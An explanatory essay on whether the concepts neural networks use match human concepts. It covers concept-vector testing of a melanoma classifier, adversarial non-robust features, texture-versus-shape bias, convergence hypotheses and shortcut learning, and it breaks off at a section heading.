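# When the concepts a neural network uses differ from the concepts people name

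## What it means to explain a network in human concepts

A concept-based explanation describes what an artificial neural network does in terms of categories that people already name, such as "striped" or "melanoma". A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, which training sets through repeated small corrections on examples. Doctors and engineers can't interpret these values directly, so researchers translate them into words. But training pushes a network towards correct answers whether or not it uses human categories to reach them. The words may therefore describe the network's workings inaccurately, and the inaccuracy can be hard to notice.

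When dermatologists examine a magnified photograph of a skin lesion, one thing they look for is streaks, dark lines that extend outwards from it. Regular streaks point to a harmless lesion, while irregular ones, which are brown-black and lie unevenly along the edge, are a clue to melanoma, a dangerous cancer. In *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020) examined whether a network relies on the same signs. They took a classifier that a laboratory at the University of Campinas had built to distinguish melanoma from ordinary moles and seborrhoeic keratosis, another skin growth. Using a collection in which experts had labelled 237 photographs "irregular streaks", they computed a direction inside the network and gave it that name. Moving the network's internal state along this direction tended to raise its output for melanoma and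 lower its output for moles, and the direction for regular streaks had the opposite effect. They concluded that the network uses disease-related concepts "in the correct way", and hoped that physicians would trust such systems more.

A network that gives this result could be working in several different ways. It may detect uneven dark lines at the edge of the lesion and be more likely to predict melanoma because of them, which is how a doctor would understand "relies on irregular streaks". It may instead depend on something that tends to accompany melanoma in the photographs. *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a widely used public collection, dark corners are far more common in melanoma images than in benign ones, and that a network trained on the collection tends to predict melanoma when the corners are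 dark. The paper also cites an experiment by Bissoto and colleagues in which a network reached an AUC of 73% with the lesions completely covered (50% is guessing and 100% is a perfect ranking). A third possibility is that the direction named "irregular streaks" represents streaks of any sort, or a generally malignant look. Finally, the network may detect streaks accurately while its prediction depends on some other property whose direction overlaps with the one for streaks. A hospital would need to know which of these is true of its network, since one that depends on dark corners may fail as soon as the clinic changes its camera.

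### Layers, activations and directions

A network of this kind computes in layers. The photograph enters as a list of pixel values, and each layer turns the list it receives into a new list of numbers. The last layer gives one number for each possible diagnosis. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and each position in the list is a unit, or neuron. Language models also compute in layers, but their input is pieces of text instead of pixels.

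A list of *m* numbers is also a point in a space of *m* dimensions, called activation space, so each photograph has a point in this space. A direction in the space is a way of changing all *m* numbers together in fixed proportions. To find how far an input's activations lie along a direction, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results (the dot product). Researchers study directions as well as single units because a network often spreads one piece of information over many units. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and lists counterexamples in which the network's representation is not linear.

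### Concepts and features

A concept is a category that people name and can apply to examples. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations, whether or not people have a word for it. Usage varies. Barez and colleagues use "concept" for any distinct, reusable unit of information, including units with no natural human description, and "feature" for the corresponding structure in activation space. The narrower sense of "concept" is more useful for asking whether human categories match the network's, because it gives the two different names.

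People usually convey a concept to a network through examples, which do not fully determine the concept. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, explains this using Frege's distinction between a concept's extension, the collection of things that fall under it, and its meaning. A set of photographs of planes fixes part of an extension, but it does not settle whether the network has learned "plane" or, in Räz's example, "shiny tube with horizontal bars", since both descriptions fit the same regions of the pictures. More and better-chosen photographs narrow the possibilities but still leave more than one. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), an analysis of features in language models, argues that researchers must not only describe a feature in human terms but also show that its role in the network's computation is similar to the concept's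 role in human thinking.

A network can encode a concept without using it. A concept is encoded when it can be read from the network's activations, and a feature is used when the network's computation draws on it to produce the output. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) treats these as separate questions. They can have different answers because a layer with hundreds of units carries a lot of information about its input, and later layers may ignore much of it. A lesion classifier, for example, might encode the position of the ruler in a photograph even though moving the ruler would change no diagnosis. Some definitions of "feature" include use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) provisionally describes a feature as a correspondence between something inside the model and an outside condition that the model exploits for its task. By that definition,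 something the model doesn't use isn't a feature, but in practice it is often unclear whether the model uses it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a network is faithful if it describes what the network's computation relies on, and plausible if people find it coherent and convincing. The standard reference for this distinction is Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which points out that an explanation can have either property without the other. Their example is a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then comments on a model's decisions. Its comments will sound right because it was trained to imitate such explanations, but they may not describe how the model made its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

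The streaks result is highly plausible, and Lucieri and colleagues stress that their findings closely match the diagnostic criteria in the medical literature. But this match is evidence about the network only if a network that worked differently would probably not have produced it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this a general requirement: a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. The paper cites evidence that some explanation methods gave the same output after researchers replaced a network's trained values with random ones, so those outputs could not have explained anything the network had learned. It also adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

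No one can look up the true explanation of a network's behavior and compare a proposed explanation with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, notes that researchers judge faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions, and that the results can vary across tasks and models. It calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

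### The basic tools

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict from a network's activations whether a concept is present, for instance whether a word is a noun. They train it on an example set of labelled inputs, some with the concept and some without. If the probe does well on inputs it wasn't trained on, the network encodes the concept, or at least something that correlates with it in the example set.

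A concept vector is a direction in activation space that researchers compute from a set of examples and name after a concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the usual method. To get a vector for "striped", researchers run pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network up to a chosen layer. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations, and take the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side. Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 pictures from a search engine. The vector's name comes only from the example set, so the vector can rank pictures in unexpected ways. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their closeness to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came out on top, presumably because of the suits in the CEO photographs.

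An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an activation, made to see how the output changes. For example, a researcher can paint the streaks out of a photograph or remove the "streaks" direction from the network's activations. Probes give evidence about what a network encodes, but getting evidence about what it uses requires interventions or something equivalent. The researcher must still check whether the change affected only the named concept.

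A sparse autoencoder approaches the matter from the other end. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$a(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation vector for input $x$, the $d_i$ are the dictionary's directions, and most of the weights $\alpha_i(x)$ are zero for any one input. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. A researcher using a concept vector starts from a word and looks for a direction, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns the directions first, and a person or a language model then finds a word for each latent, usually by looking at the inputs on which it is most active.

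### Testing with concept vectors

Kim and colleagues devised their vectors for a test known as TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, and it is the test behind the claim about streaks. Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of layer $l$ on input $x$, and $v_C^l$ for the concept vector of concept $C$ in that layer, scaled to length one. Let $h_{l,k}$ be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the output for class $k$. The sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept, at input $x$, is the directional derivative

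$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

In words: take the activations for one photograph, push them a very small step along the concept vector, and see how fast the output for "melanoma" rises or falls. The TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs for which it rises. Let $X_k$ be the set of all inputs that belong to class $k$, and $n_k$ the number of them. Let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not. Then

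$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{x \in X_k} \mathbf{1}\left[ S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0 \right]$$

The score is the fraction of photographs in which the push raises the melanoma output, regardless of how much. If the push raises the output slightly in 90 photographs out of 100 and cuts it sharply in the other ten, the score is 0.9, the same as if the 90 increases were large. A high score therefore does not mean that the concept matters much. Kim and colleagues state that the score ignores magnitude and mention that one could build a measure that uses it instead.

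Any two sets of pictures will yield a vector, even two random sets, so the method includes a significance test. The researcher repeats the training, typically 500 times, with different random counterexamples, and accepts the concept only if the scores differ reliably from 0.5. Lucieri and colleagues ran a smaller version, with 20 vectors per concept and 50 random vectors for comparison. The test screens out chance results, but not the effect of something that regularly occurs with the concept. Irregular streaks, for example, are a sign of melanoma, so photographs that show them will more often be photographs of melanoma. Unless the researcher matches the two groups of examples for diagnosis, the vector may point partly towards "melanoma" itself, which the network has learned to distinguish. A push in such a direction will raise the melanoma output on every rerun. In the study, benign signs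 favoured moles and malignant signs favoured melanoma. A network that worked like a dermatologist would produce this pattern, but one would also expect it if each vector pointed partly towards one of the diagnoses.

TCAV has had some successes. Kim and colleagues added printed captions to photographs, trained some networks that depended on the caption and others that depended on the object, and found that the scores closely matched what each network was known to use. But streaks and malignancy are harder to separate than captions and cabs. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, also observe that even a trustworthy score shows only that a concept is related to the output, and that the most important concept may be one nobody thought to test.

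### Four ways a name can fail

A name can fail to fit what a network does in four ways:

- The network uses a correlate of the concept. An explanation names the streaks, and the output depends on the dark corners of the photograph. If the association holds in the training data but not in the cases where the model is meant to work, it is a spurious correlation, and a network that has learned to use it has learned a shortcut.
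- The named vector or unit mixes several concepts. Räz cites a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. This condition is entanglement, and Nicolson and colleagues met it in a melanoma classifier, where vectors for opposite concepts often resembled each other more than anything else.
- The two categories overlap only in part. *FaCT* (2025), a study of image classifiers, found a unit of explanation for the windows of a minivan, a part that the human annotators of the dataset had not marked off. Sparse autoencoders have their own version, absorption, in which a latent with a general label stays silent on some of the cases that the label covers.
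- No human word exists. Räz raises the possibility that adversarial examples, images with alterations that fool a network, contain patterns that really do help prediction and that people cannot grasp.

The first two, correlates and entanglement, are easy to confuse because both can give "streaks" a high score in a network that makes little use of streaks. If the network has learned a correlate, the remedy is different training data or a different network. Entanglement can be a fault of the measurement alone. The network may handle streaks just as a dermatologist would, while the vector that researchers fitted to their photographs points in a different direction, and a better example set may be all that is needed. Partial overlap is a matter of degree and probably very common, since human categories have fuzzy edges too. Lucieri and colleagues note that doctors often disagree about whether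 a lesion shows a given sign. A name that fits a feature perfectly can also mislead if the network encodes the feature but does not use it.

For the first three failures, a careful researcher can hope to find a more accurate description in ordinary language, such as "dark corners" or "cats and cars". The fourth can't be fixed this way, and Barez and colleagues report that research has hardly explored it because most work concentrates on concepts that people can easily understand.

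## Whether networks and people divide the world in the same way

An explanation in human words can be faithful only if some of the features a network uses match categories that people have. There is a general argument that many of them will not:

1. Training rewards a network for using whatever predicts the right answer.
2. Many properties that predict the right answer are ones that people don't notice or have no word for.
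3. Trained networks will therefore use some features that have no human name, and an explanation in human words will either leave these out or give them a misleading name.

The third step doesn't quite follow from the other two. A property that predicts the answer may still be too hard for a network to learn, or may add nothing to what the network already gets from visible properties. So the argument also needs evidence that networks learn and use such properties.

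The first step is nearly true. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, point out that training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and that using a tail or an ear lowers the loss no more than using any other equally predictive pattern. But networks learn some predictive patterns more easily than others. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, write that networks tend to learn the simplest features that will do the task. More accurately, then, training rewards whatever predicts the answer and is easy for the particular network to learn. Whether this brings networks closer to people depends on whether people find the same things easy.

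On the second step, Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, imagines a network that must tell sweaters from shoes. It could use the object's shape, which defines the class, or cues such as laces and pleats, which people also use. It could also use backgrounds that happen to differ in the dataset, or the fine texture typical of sweaters. The argument needs properties like this texture, which is a reliable cue but not one people use. Freiesleben speculates that such properties outnumber the ones people use, though it is hard to see how anyone would count them.

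### Machine concepts and human concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that networks and people divide the world differently. They draw two overlapping sets, *M* for machine concepts (roughly what other researchers call features) and *H* for human concepts, each containing some concepts that the other lacks. Their example of a machine concept outside *H* comes from the 2016 match between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised expert players, and it went on to win. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the program may have recognised a general pattern on the board for which people had no concept. But AlphaGo also searches through possible continuations, so the move could instead have come from a long calculation over familiar patterns.

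Hewitt and colleagues expect that even where a human concept and a machine concept seem the same, careful inspection would show a difference. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a product review was favourable, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues accept that the label is reasonable at first glance, but think the unit probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways that no one has yet worked out. They recommend new words for such concepts, partly because researchers who use a familiar word are more likely to assume they already know what they have found.

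This is a prediction, and how much it matters depends on how closely the concepts must match. If any difference counts, *M* and *H* probably have no concepts in common, but neither do two people, who will disagree about some mildly sarcastic reviews. A word that doesn't match exactly can still be good enough for an explanation, provided its errors are rare in the cases where people will rely on the explanation and are of a kind they would expect.

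### Predictive patterns that people can't see

The best-known evidence for the mismatch comes from adversarial examples. In one case, a network correctly classified a photograph of a panda, but after researchers added noise too faint for a person to see, it classified the photograph as a gibbon with higher confidence. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the noise changes properties that actually predict the class, whereas many researchers had regarded such errors as aberrations.

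They define a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image, for instance how furry it is. Suppose that there are two classes, and the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Write $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ for the average over images $x$ and labels $y$ from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho, \quad \rho > 0$$

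It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that an adversary can make within a permitted set $\Delta(x)$, usually a set of changes too small for a person to notice:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\,\Big] \ge \gamma, \quad \gamma > 0$$

A feature that meets the first condition for some $\rho$ but fails the second for every $\gamma$ is useful but non-robust. It helps classify ordinary images, but an adversary can reverse it with a change that people can't see.

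Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist in real photographs in an experiment with images that look mislabelled. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, including cats, deer and aeroplanes.

1. They trained an ordinary network on the collection.
2. For each training picture they chose a new target class. In one version they chose it at random. In the other they followed a fixed rule, so that, say, every cat became a "deer".
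3. They adjusted the pixels very slightly until the trained network assigned the picture to the target class. A person still sees a cat.
4. They gave the picture the target class as its label, so that it appears to be simply wrong.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on nothing but these pictures.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

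The new network was right on 63.3% of the test photographs when the targets were random and on 43.7% when they followed the rule. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gives 95.3%. On a version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

The lower figure is stronger evidence that the new network learned from the faint patterns added in the third step. With random targets, a little information from the visible shapes can leak into the labels, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement showing that this accounts for a small part of the accuracy. With the fixed rule, anything the network learns from visible shapes lowers its test accuracy, because it has learned that things shaped like cats are deer. A network that relied on visible shapes would do worse than guessing. The new network could only have reached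 43.7% by using the faint patterns, so they must also occur in ordinary photographs of deer. The first network used them too, since changing them was enough to change its output.

Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%, but they also found a limit to the explanation. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting values and checked whether alterations that fooled the original also changed the copies' outputs. An alteration that did so had probably changed a real property of the data. One that fooled only the original had exploited a flaw peculiar to that network, which they call an adversarial bug. About 64% of the successful alterations from the weakest attacks had little effect on the copies, compared with 0.2% from attacks eight times as strong. When they built the mislabelled dataset from alterations designed to fool only one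 network, the networks trained on it scored 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing. A single adversarial example is therefore weak evidence that a network uses an unnamed feature, particularly if the alteration is tiny.

The same paper gives a rough idea of how much a network gains from brittle patterns. Adversarial training, in which the network trains on images altered to make brittle patterns unreliable, lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 94.1% to 87.8%, so most of the pictures can be classified without much help from these patterns.

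It is less clear that the patterns are beyond human understanding. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but their definition concerns only how a feature behaves under small changes, not whether people can understand it. The texture of knitted wool might be easy to disturb and still have a name. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of non-robust feature. Some are artefacts of the dataset that have nothing to do with robust features. Others are small patterns that look meaningless in isolation but are closely connected to larger patterns that people recognise. The paper argues that non-robust features may therefore be easier to interpret than the noise suggests. Consistent with this, Crawford and colleagues trained a network on images meant to contain only robust features and found that it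 still came to depend on brittle ones. They take this, together with earlier work, to mean that robust features contain non-robust ones. If so, the word "ear" might correctly describe what a network responds to in ordinary photographs, even though the network recognises the ear from fragments that no one would call parts of an ear.

People can sometimes predict a network's mistakes. In experiments by Zhou and Firestone, people predicted the wrong labels that a network would give to adversarial images. Boge (2024), discussing these experiments in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, argues that the images were a selected subset, on which human and machine recognition still partly agree.

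Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network depends on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. In their view, methods that make an explanation look more natural worsen the problem by hiding patterns that the network uses. Their conclusion is too strong if it applies to every explanation of every decision. A network may use ears and faint patterns together, and a partial explanation that mentions only the ears is still true, though it would be false if it claimed to be complete.

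All of these experiments, including the 2026 replication, tested image classifiers of mid-2010s types or similar ones, and they show that the mismatch exists in those models. For language models, Hewitt and colleagues point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically alter the response. This shows that something people would overlook affects the output, but it could be a blind spot like Crawford's bugs. The mislabelled pictures are stronger evidence because they also show that the overlooked pattern carries real information.

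### Texture and shape

Another line of evidence concerns properties that people can see and name but tend not to rely on. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks trained on ImageNet classify objects mainly by texture, whereas people go by shape. They used a technique called style transfer to make images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. The test set has 1,280 of these images in 16 categories. If a network gives the shape's category for $n_s$ images and the texture's for $n_t$, its shape bias is

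$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that people choose shape over texture about 95% of the time, while the networks leaned towards texture. If this is right, saying that a network "recognised a cat" can mislead even when its answer is correct, because a listener will think of the cat's outline and the network may have responded to the fur.

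Later work has found faults in this test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, observe that the texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives the network more texture than shape to use. The textures also contain pieces of contour. People in the original study answered by clicking on icons that showed objects' outlines, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape. *Visual Anagrams* reports that removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as retraining them on stylised images did.

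In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out another problem with the formula. A network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same shape bias, 0.8, as one that identifies 80% and 20%, although the first recognises very little. They also asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, their agreement about the textures was only 0.29. If people can't tell what a texture is supposed to be, the test is a poor measure of anyone's preference for it.

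Burgert and colleagues took a different approach. They removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To suppress texture they smoothed the surfaces while keeping the edges, and to suppress shape they cut the image into squares and shuffled them. A coarse grid of nine squares destroys the overall outline, and a finer grid of 36 breaks up the parts of the object too. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the images. The share of the original accuracy that each retained was:

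| | Texture suppressed | Outline shuffled (9 squares) | Parts shuffled (36 squares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | – | – | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer design | – | – | 65% |
| People | – | – | 76% |

The network with basic training still performed quite well without texture. It depended on local shape, the form of small parts, much more than people did. Modern training removed most of this difference without changing the network's design. Of all the models in the study, those trained on images paired with text came closest to people. "Networks see texture, people see shape" is therefore no longer a safe summary, though these results don't entirely refute Geirhos and colleagues, because which cue a network prefers when two conflict is a different measure from how much accuracy it loses when one is removed.

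Other recent results also suggest that the preference depends on training. *Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025) reports that networks trained first on line drawings made more decisions by shape. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image networks still favoured texture on a small benchmark, but guiding their training with language moved them towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that models trained to generate images favour shape much more than traditional classifiers do. All three use images with conflicting shapes and textures, so the criticisms of such images apply to them too, but their results are consistent with Burgert's experiment, which doesn't use such images.

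The kind of data also matters. Burgert and colleagues found that models for everyday photographs rely most on shape, models for satellite images rely more on texture, and models for medical images emphasise colour. This gives some initial reason to doubt an explanation of a medical classifier in terms of streaks, which are shapes.

### Evidence that networks arrive at human concepts

If training rewards any concept that helps a network predict, it should also reward human concepts when they predict well. Chess is a good test of this because AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, learned the game by playing against itself, without any human games. In 2022 McGrath and colleagues trained probes to predict chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations. Many of these concepts came from the scoring rules of a conventional chess program, which reflect what human players care about, such as material balance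 and king safety. The probes could predict many of the concepts, and did so better as AlphaZero's training progressed.

Nobody gave AlphaZero the human chess concepts that probes detect in it, which is evidence against a sweeping mismatch between networks' concepts and people's. But probes can't show that AlphaZero uses these concepts to choose moves, and Hewitt and colleagues say only that this line of work found "correlates" of human concepts. A later study extracted patterns from AlphaZero that were new to grandmasters, which is evidence for some mismatch.

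Boge reviews some clearer cases from physics. Iten and colleagues trained a network called SciNet on simulated recordings of a swinging pendulum to predict its later position. The network had to pass everything it had learned about the pendulum through three units. After training, one unit tracked the damping constant in the physicists' equation and another tracked the spring constant, although no one had given the network either constant. The third unit was barely active, because two numbers are enough.

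Chang and colleagues tested whether a network uses a quantity that physicists have named. They trained the network to pick out simulated particle collisions that involved a hypothetical new particle. They then reweighted the data so that the particle's mass, which physicists calculate from the measured energies and momenta, no longer distinguished these collisions from others. In one of their two simulations, the network then did no better than chance. In the other, it fell to chance once they had also removed the information in a second quantity that physicists use. The network evidently relied on the information that physicists call mass, although it received only more basic measurements.

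Both examples, however, come from domains that people have already described with a few exact quantities, and the simulations follow the equations that relate those quantities. A network can hardly predict a simulated pendulum well without recovering the constants. No comparable equation exists for melanoma, or for whether a review is favourable.

Freiesleben also points out that engineers routinely adapt a network trained for one task to another with little new data. This would not work if networks learned only patterns peculiar to one dataset, so some of the features they learn are general. But a general feature need not be one that people use, as the faint patterns in the mislabelled pictures show.

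### The convergence view

Some researchers expect networks and people to end up dividing the world in much the same way. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. He argues that in most physical systems, only a small summary of the details affects anything far away. The positions of the molecules in a gas hardly matter to a distant observer, but the temperature and pressure do. Any learner that needs to predict the world should therefore learn much the same summaries, including human concepts such as "tree". If he is right, a capable network will have features that match many human words, because both come from the structure of the world.

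In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models grow larger and more capable, their activations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if some models train on pictures and others on text. Using pictures with captions, they measured whether items that lie close together in one model also do so in another. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. In 2025 Jha and colleagues tested a stronger version of the hypothesis with text alone. They translated between the activation spaces of different text models without any matched examples, which would hardly work if the spaces had nothing in common.

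Hewitt and colleagues dispute the idea that scale will close the gap between machines and people. They argue that models may have seemed to converge on human thinking as they approached human performance, but that systems that exceed human performance will probably diverge from human thinking again, because they will do things that people don't know how to do. This is plausible for some tasks, but superhuman performance doesn't require new categories, since a calculator outperforms people at arithmetic with the same numbers that people use.

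For the question of whether a word fits, the trouble with the convergence results is that they compare the wrong things. Agreement between two networks about which inputs are similar doesn't attach a word to anything. Suppose that $a(x)$ is a network's activation vector for input $x$, and that a second network has the same activations turned by a rotation $Q$. Then for any two inputs

$$(Q\,a(x_i)) \cdot (Q\,a(x_j)) = a(x_i) \cdot a(x_j)$$

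so every distance and angle is the same in both networks. By any measure that uses only distances and angles, the match is perfect. Yet nothing in these numbers says which direction, if any, deserves the name "irregular streaks". Someone still has to supply the name from outside, usually with a set of examples, and examples leave room for error. In Räz's case of a network that may have learned "shiny tube with horizontal bars" rather than "plane", a second network with identical geometry would have learned the shiny tube as well.

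Measures of overall similarity can also hide the differences that matter most. They combine many inputs and directions into one score, so a feature that varies little across the test inputs will hardly affect the score, even if it determines the diagnosis in one photograph out of fifty.

Networks also converge on features that people don't share. Adversarial alterations made for one network often fool others with different designs and training data. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that this happens because the networks have learned similar non-robust features. To test the idea, they trained five types of network on the mislabelled pictures, which they had made with a network of one type. Alterations made for that original network more often fooled the types that had learned more from the pictures. So two networks can agree with each other because both depend on patterns that people can't see.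 They would also agree if both had trained on photographs in which dark corners go with melanoma.

Burgert and colleagues cite work by Muttenthaler and colleagues in which networks' agreement with the way people organise concepts depended more on the training signal than on the size of the model. That counts against the idea that scale alone will lead networks to human categories. It also makes the success of models trained on images with text harder to interpret, because these models may have learned human categories from the captions. AlphaZero and SciNet are better tests of Wentworth's hypothesis because they had no such source of human categories.

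### Real regularities that researchers can't grasp

Philosophers have mostly concluded that networks divide the world partly as people do and partly in other ways. Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By this definition, the set of human concepts changes over time. "Smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago, and people 100,000 years ago probably had concepts about hunting that nobody understands now. A feature without a name today could become a human concept once someone learned to recognise it and talk about it. Freiesleben weighs adversarial examples against transfer to new tasks and the results of concept-vector tests, and concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones.

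Boge doubts that networks have concepts at all. He argues that to have a concept, a creature must be able to combine it with other concepts and connect it to them. The network that depended on the mass of a particle had no notion of particles, collisions or decay, so it could not have used "mass" for anything outside its task. He says it instead has a functional concept proxy, an internal structure that works as a concept within a task but may fail outside it. Even a concept that a network and a person seem to share can therefore differ between them. A physicist told that the network relies on mass could infer things about the network that are false, even if the statement correctly describes its predictions on the test data.

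Boge also thinks it is a stretch to explain adversarial examples by saying that networks have alien concepts. He compares a network to a police officer who lets a wanted man through a checkpoint because the man is wearing a little make-up. We wouldn't conclude that the officer had an alien concept of the man. In Boge's view, networks learn patterns of pixels that go with certain objects, and small changes to the pixels break the connection. Ilyas and colleagues could accept most of this, since they claim only that the patterns are predictive.

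A proxy can still be the reason a network succeeds, which leads to what Boge calls the Actually Smart Hans Problem. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer, and researchers use his name for networks that succeed through shortcuts. Boge describes the opposite case, in which a network succeeds because it has found a real regularity that holds across large and complicated data, but researchers lack the concept they need to understand why its predictions are accurate. He considers this most likely in science, where progress has often required strange new concepts, such as spin in quantum mechanics. In the pendulum experiment, researchers could tell what the units tracked only because they already knew which constants to compare them with, which they would not know for an unsolved problem.

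Boge argues that this could happen but doesn't claim a confirmed scientific example. The mislabelled pictures come closest, since they contain patterns people can't see that predict well, but these patterns are easy to disturb and a scientific law should not be. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use these patterns in their own classifications if they could recognise them. It mentions that the obstacle may simply be the limits of human eyesight, in which case an instrument might help more than a new theory.

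If a melanoma classifier depends on a feature that no dermatologist can name, it is hard in practice to tell whether the feature is an accident of how one hospital takes its photographs or a sign of cancer that medicine has not yet discovered. Either would give high accuracy on test photographs from that hospital, and naming the feature with the closest human word would not show which it is. Testing on photographs from other hospitals and other cameras would help, because a feature that came from the first hospital's way of taking photographs should no longer predict melanoma there.

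## Spurious correlations and concepts missing from the list

A melanoma classifier may depend on the ruler that a doctor placed beside the lesion. Although "ruler" is an ordinary concept, an explanation in human concepts can still miss it because nobody thought to test for it. Such features are often shortcuts.

### Why training favours shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. A standard benchmark takes its training and test pictures from the same source, so anything that happens to go with the right answer in the training pictures will also go with it in the test pictures. A high score therefore can't show whether a network has learned the intended rule or a shortcut. Finding out requires test data that differ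 systematically from the training data.

They illustrate this with a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three features could separate the two: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People would go by shape, but nothing in the pictures required the network to. It used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers removed the link between location and shape.

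The network probably relied on location rather than shape because location was easier to learn, which fits the bias towards simple features that Crawford and colleagues describe. Training adjusts a network only to the extent that its answers are wrong. Once location gives the right answer for almost every training picture, hardly any errors remain from which the network could learn shape.

How much harm a shortcut does depends on how often it works. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained networks to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart. In a chosen share of the training pictures, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. They tested the networks on pictures where position was unrelated to shape. A weak association in training improved accuracy on this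 test, while a strong one reduced it almost to chance. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors everywhere in a picture, could not have learned the location rule for stars and moons. O'Mahony and colleagues' networks had convolutional layers but still learned about position, presumably through the ordinary layers that followed the convolutional ones.

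Geirhos and colleagues say that larger datasets don't remove the problem, because many of the associations exist in the world, such as cows mostly standing on grass. They also describe a pneumonia classifier that learned from X-rays taken at several hospitals and did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could predict pneumonia fairly well from the hospital's pneumonia rate alone.

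### A horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

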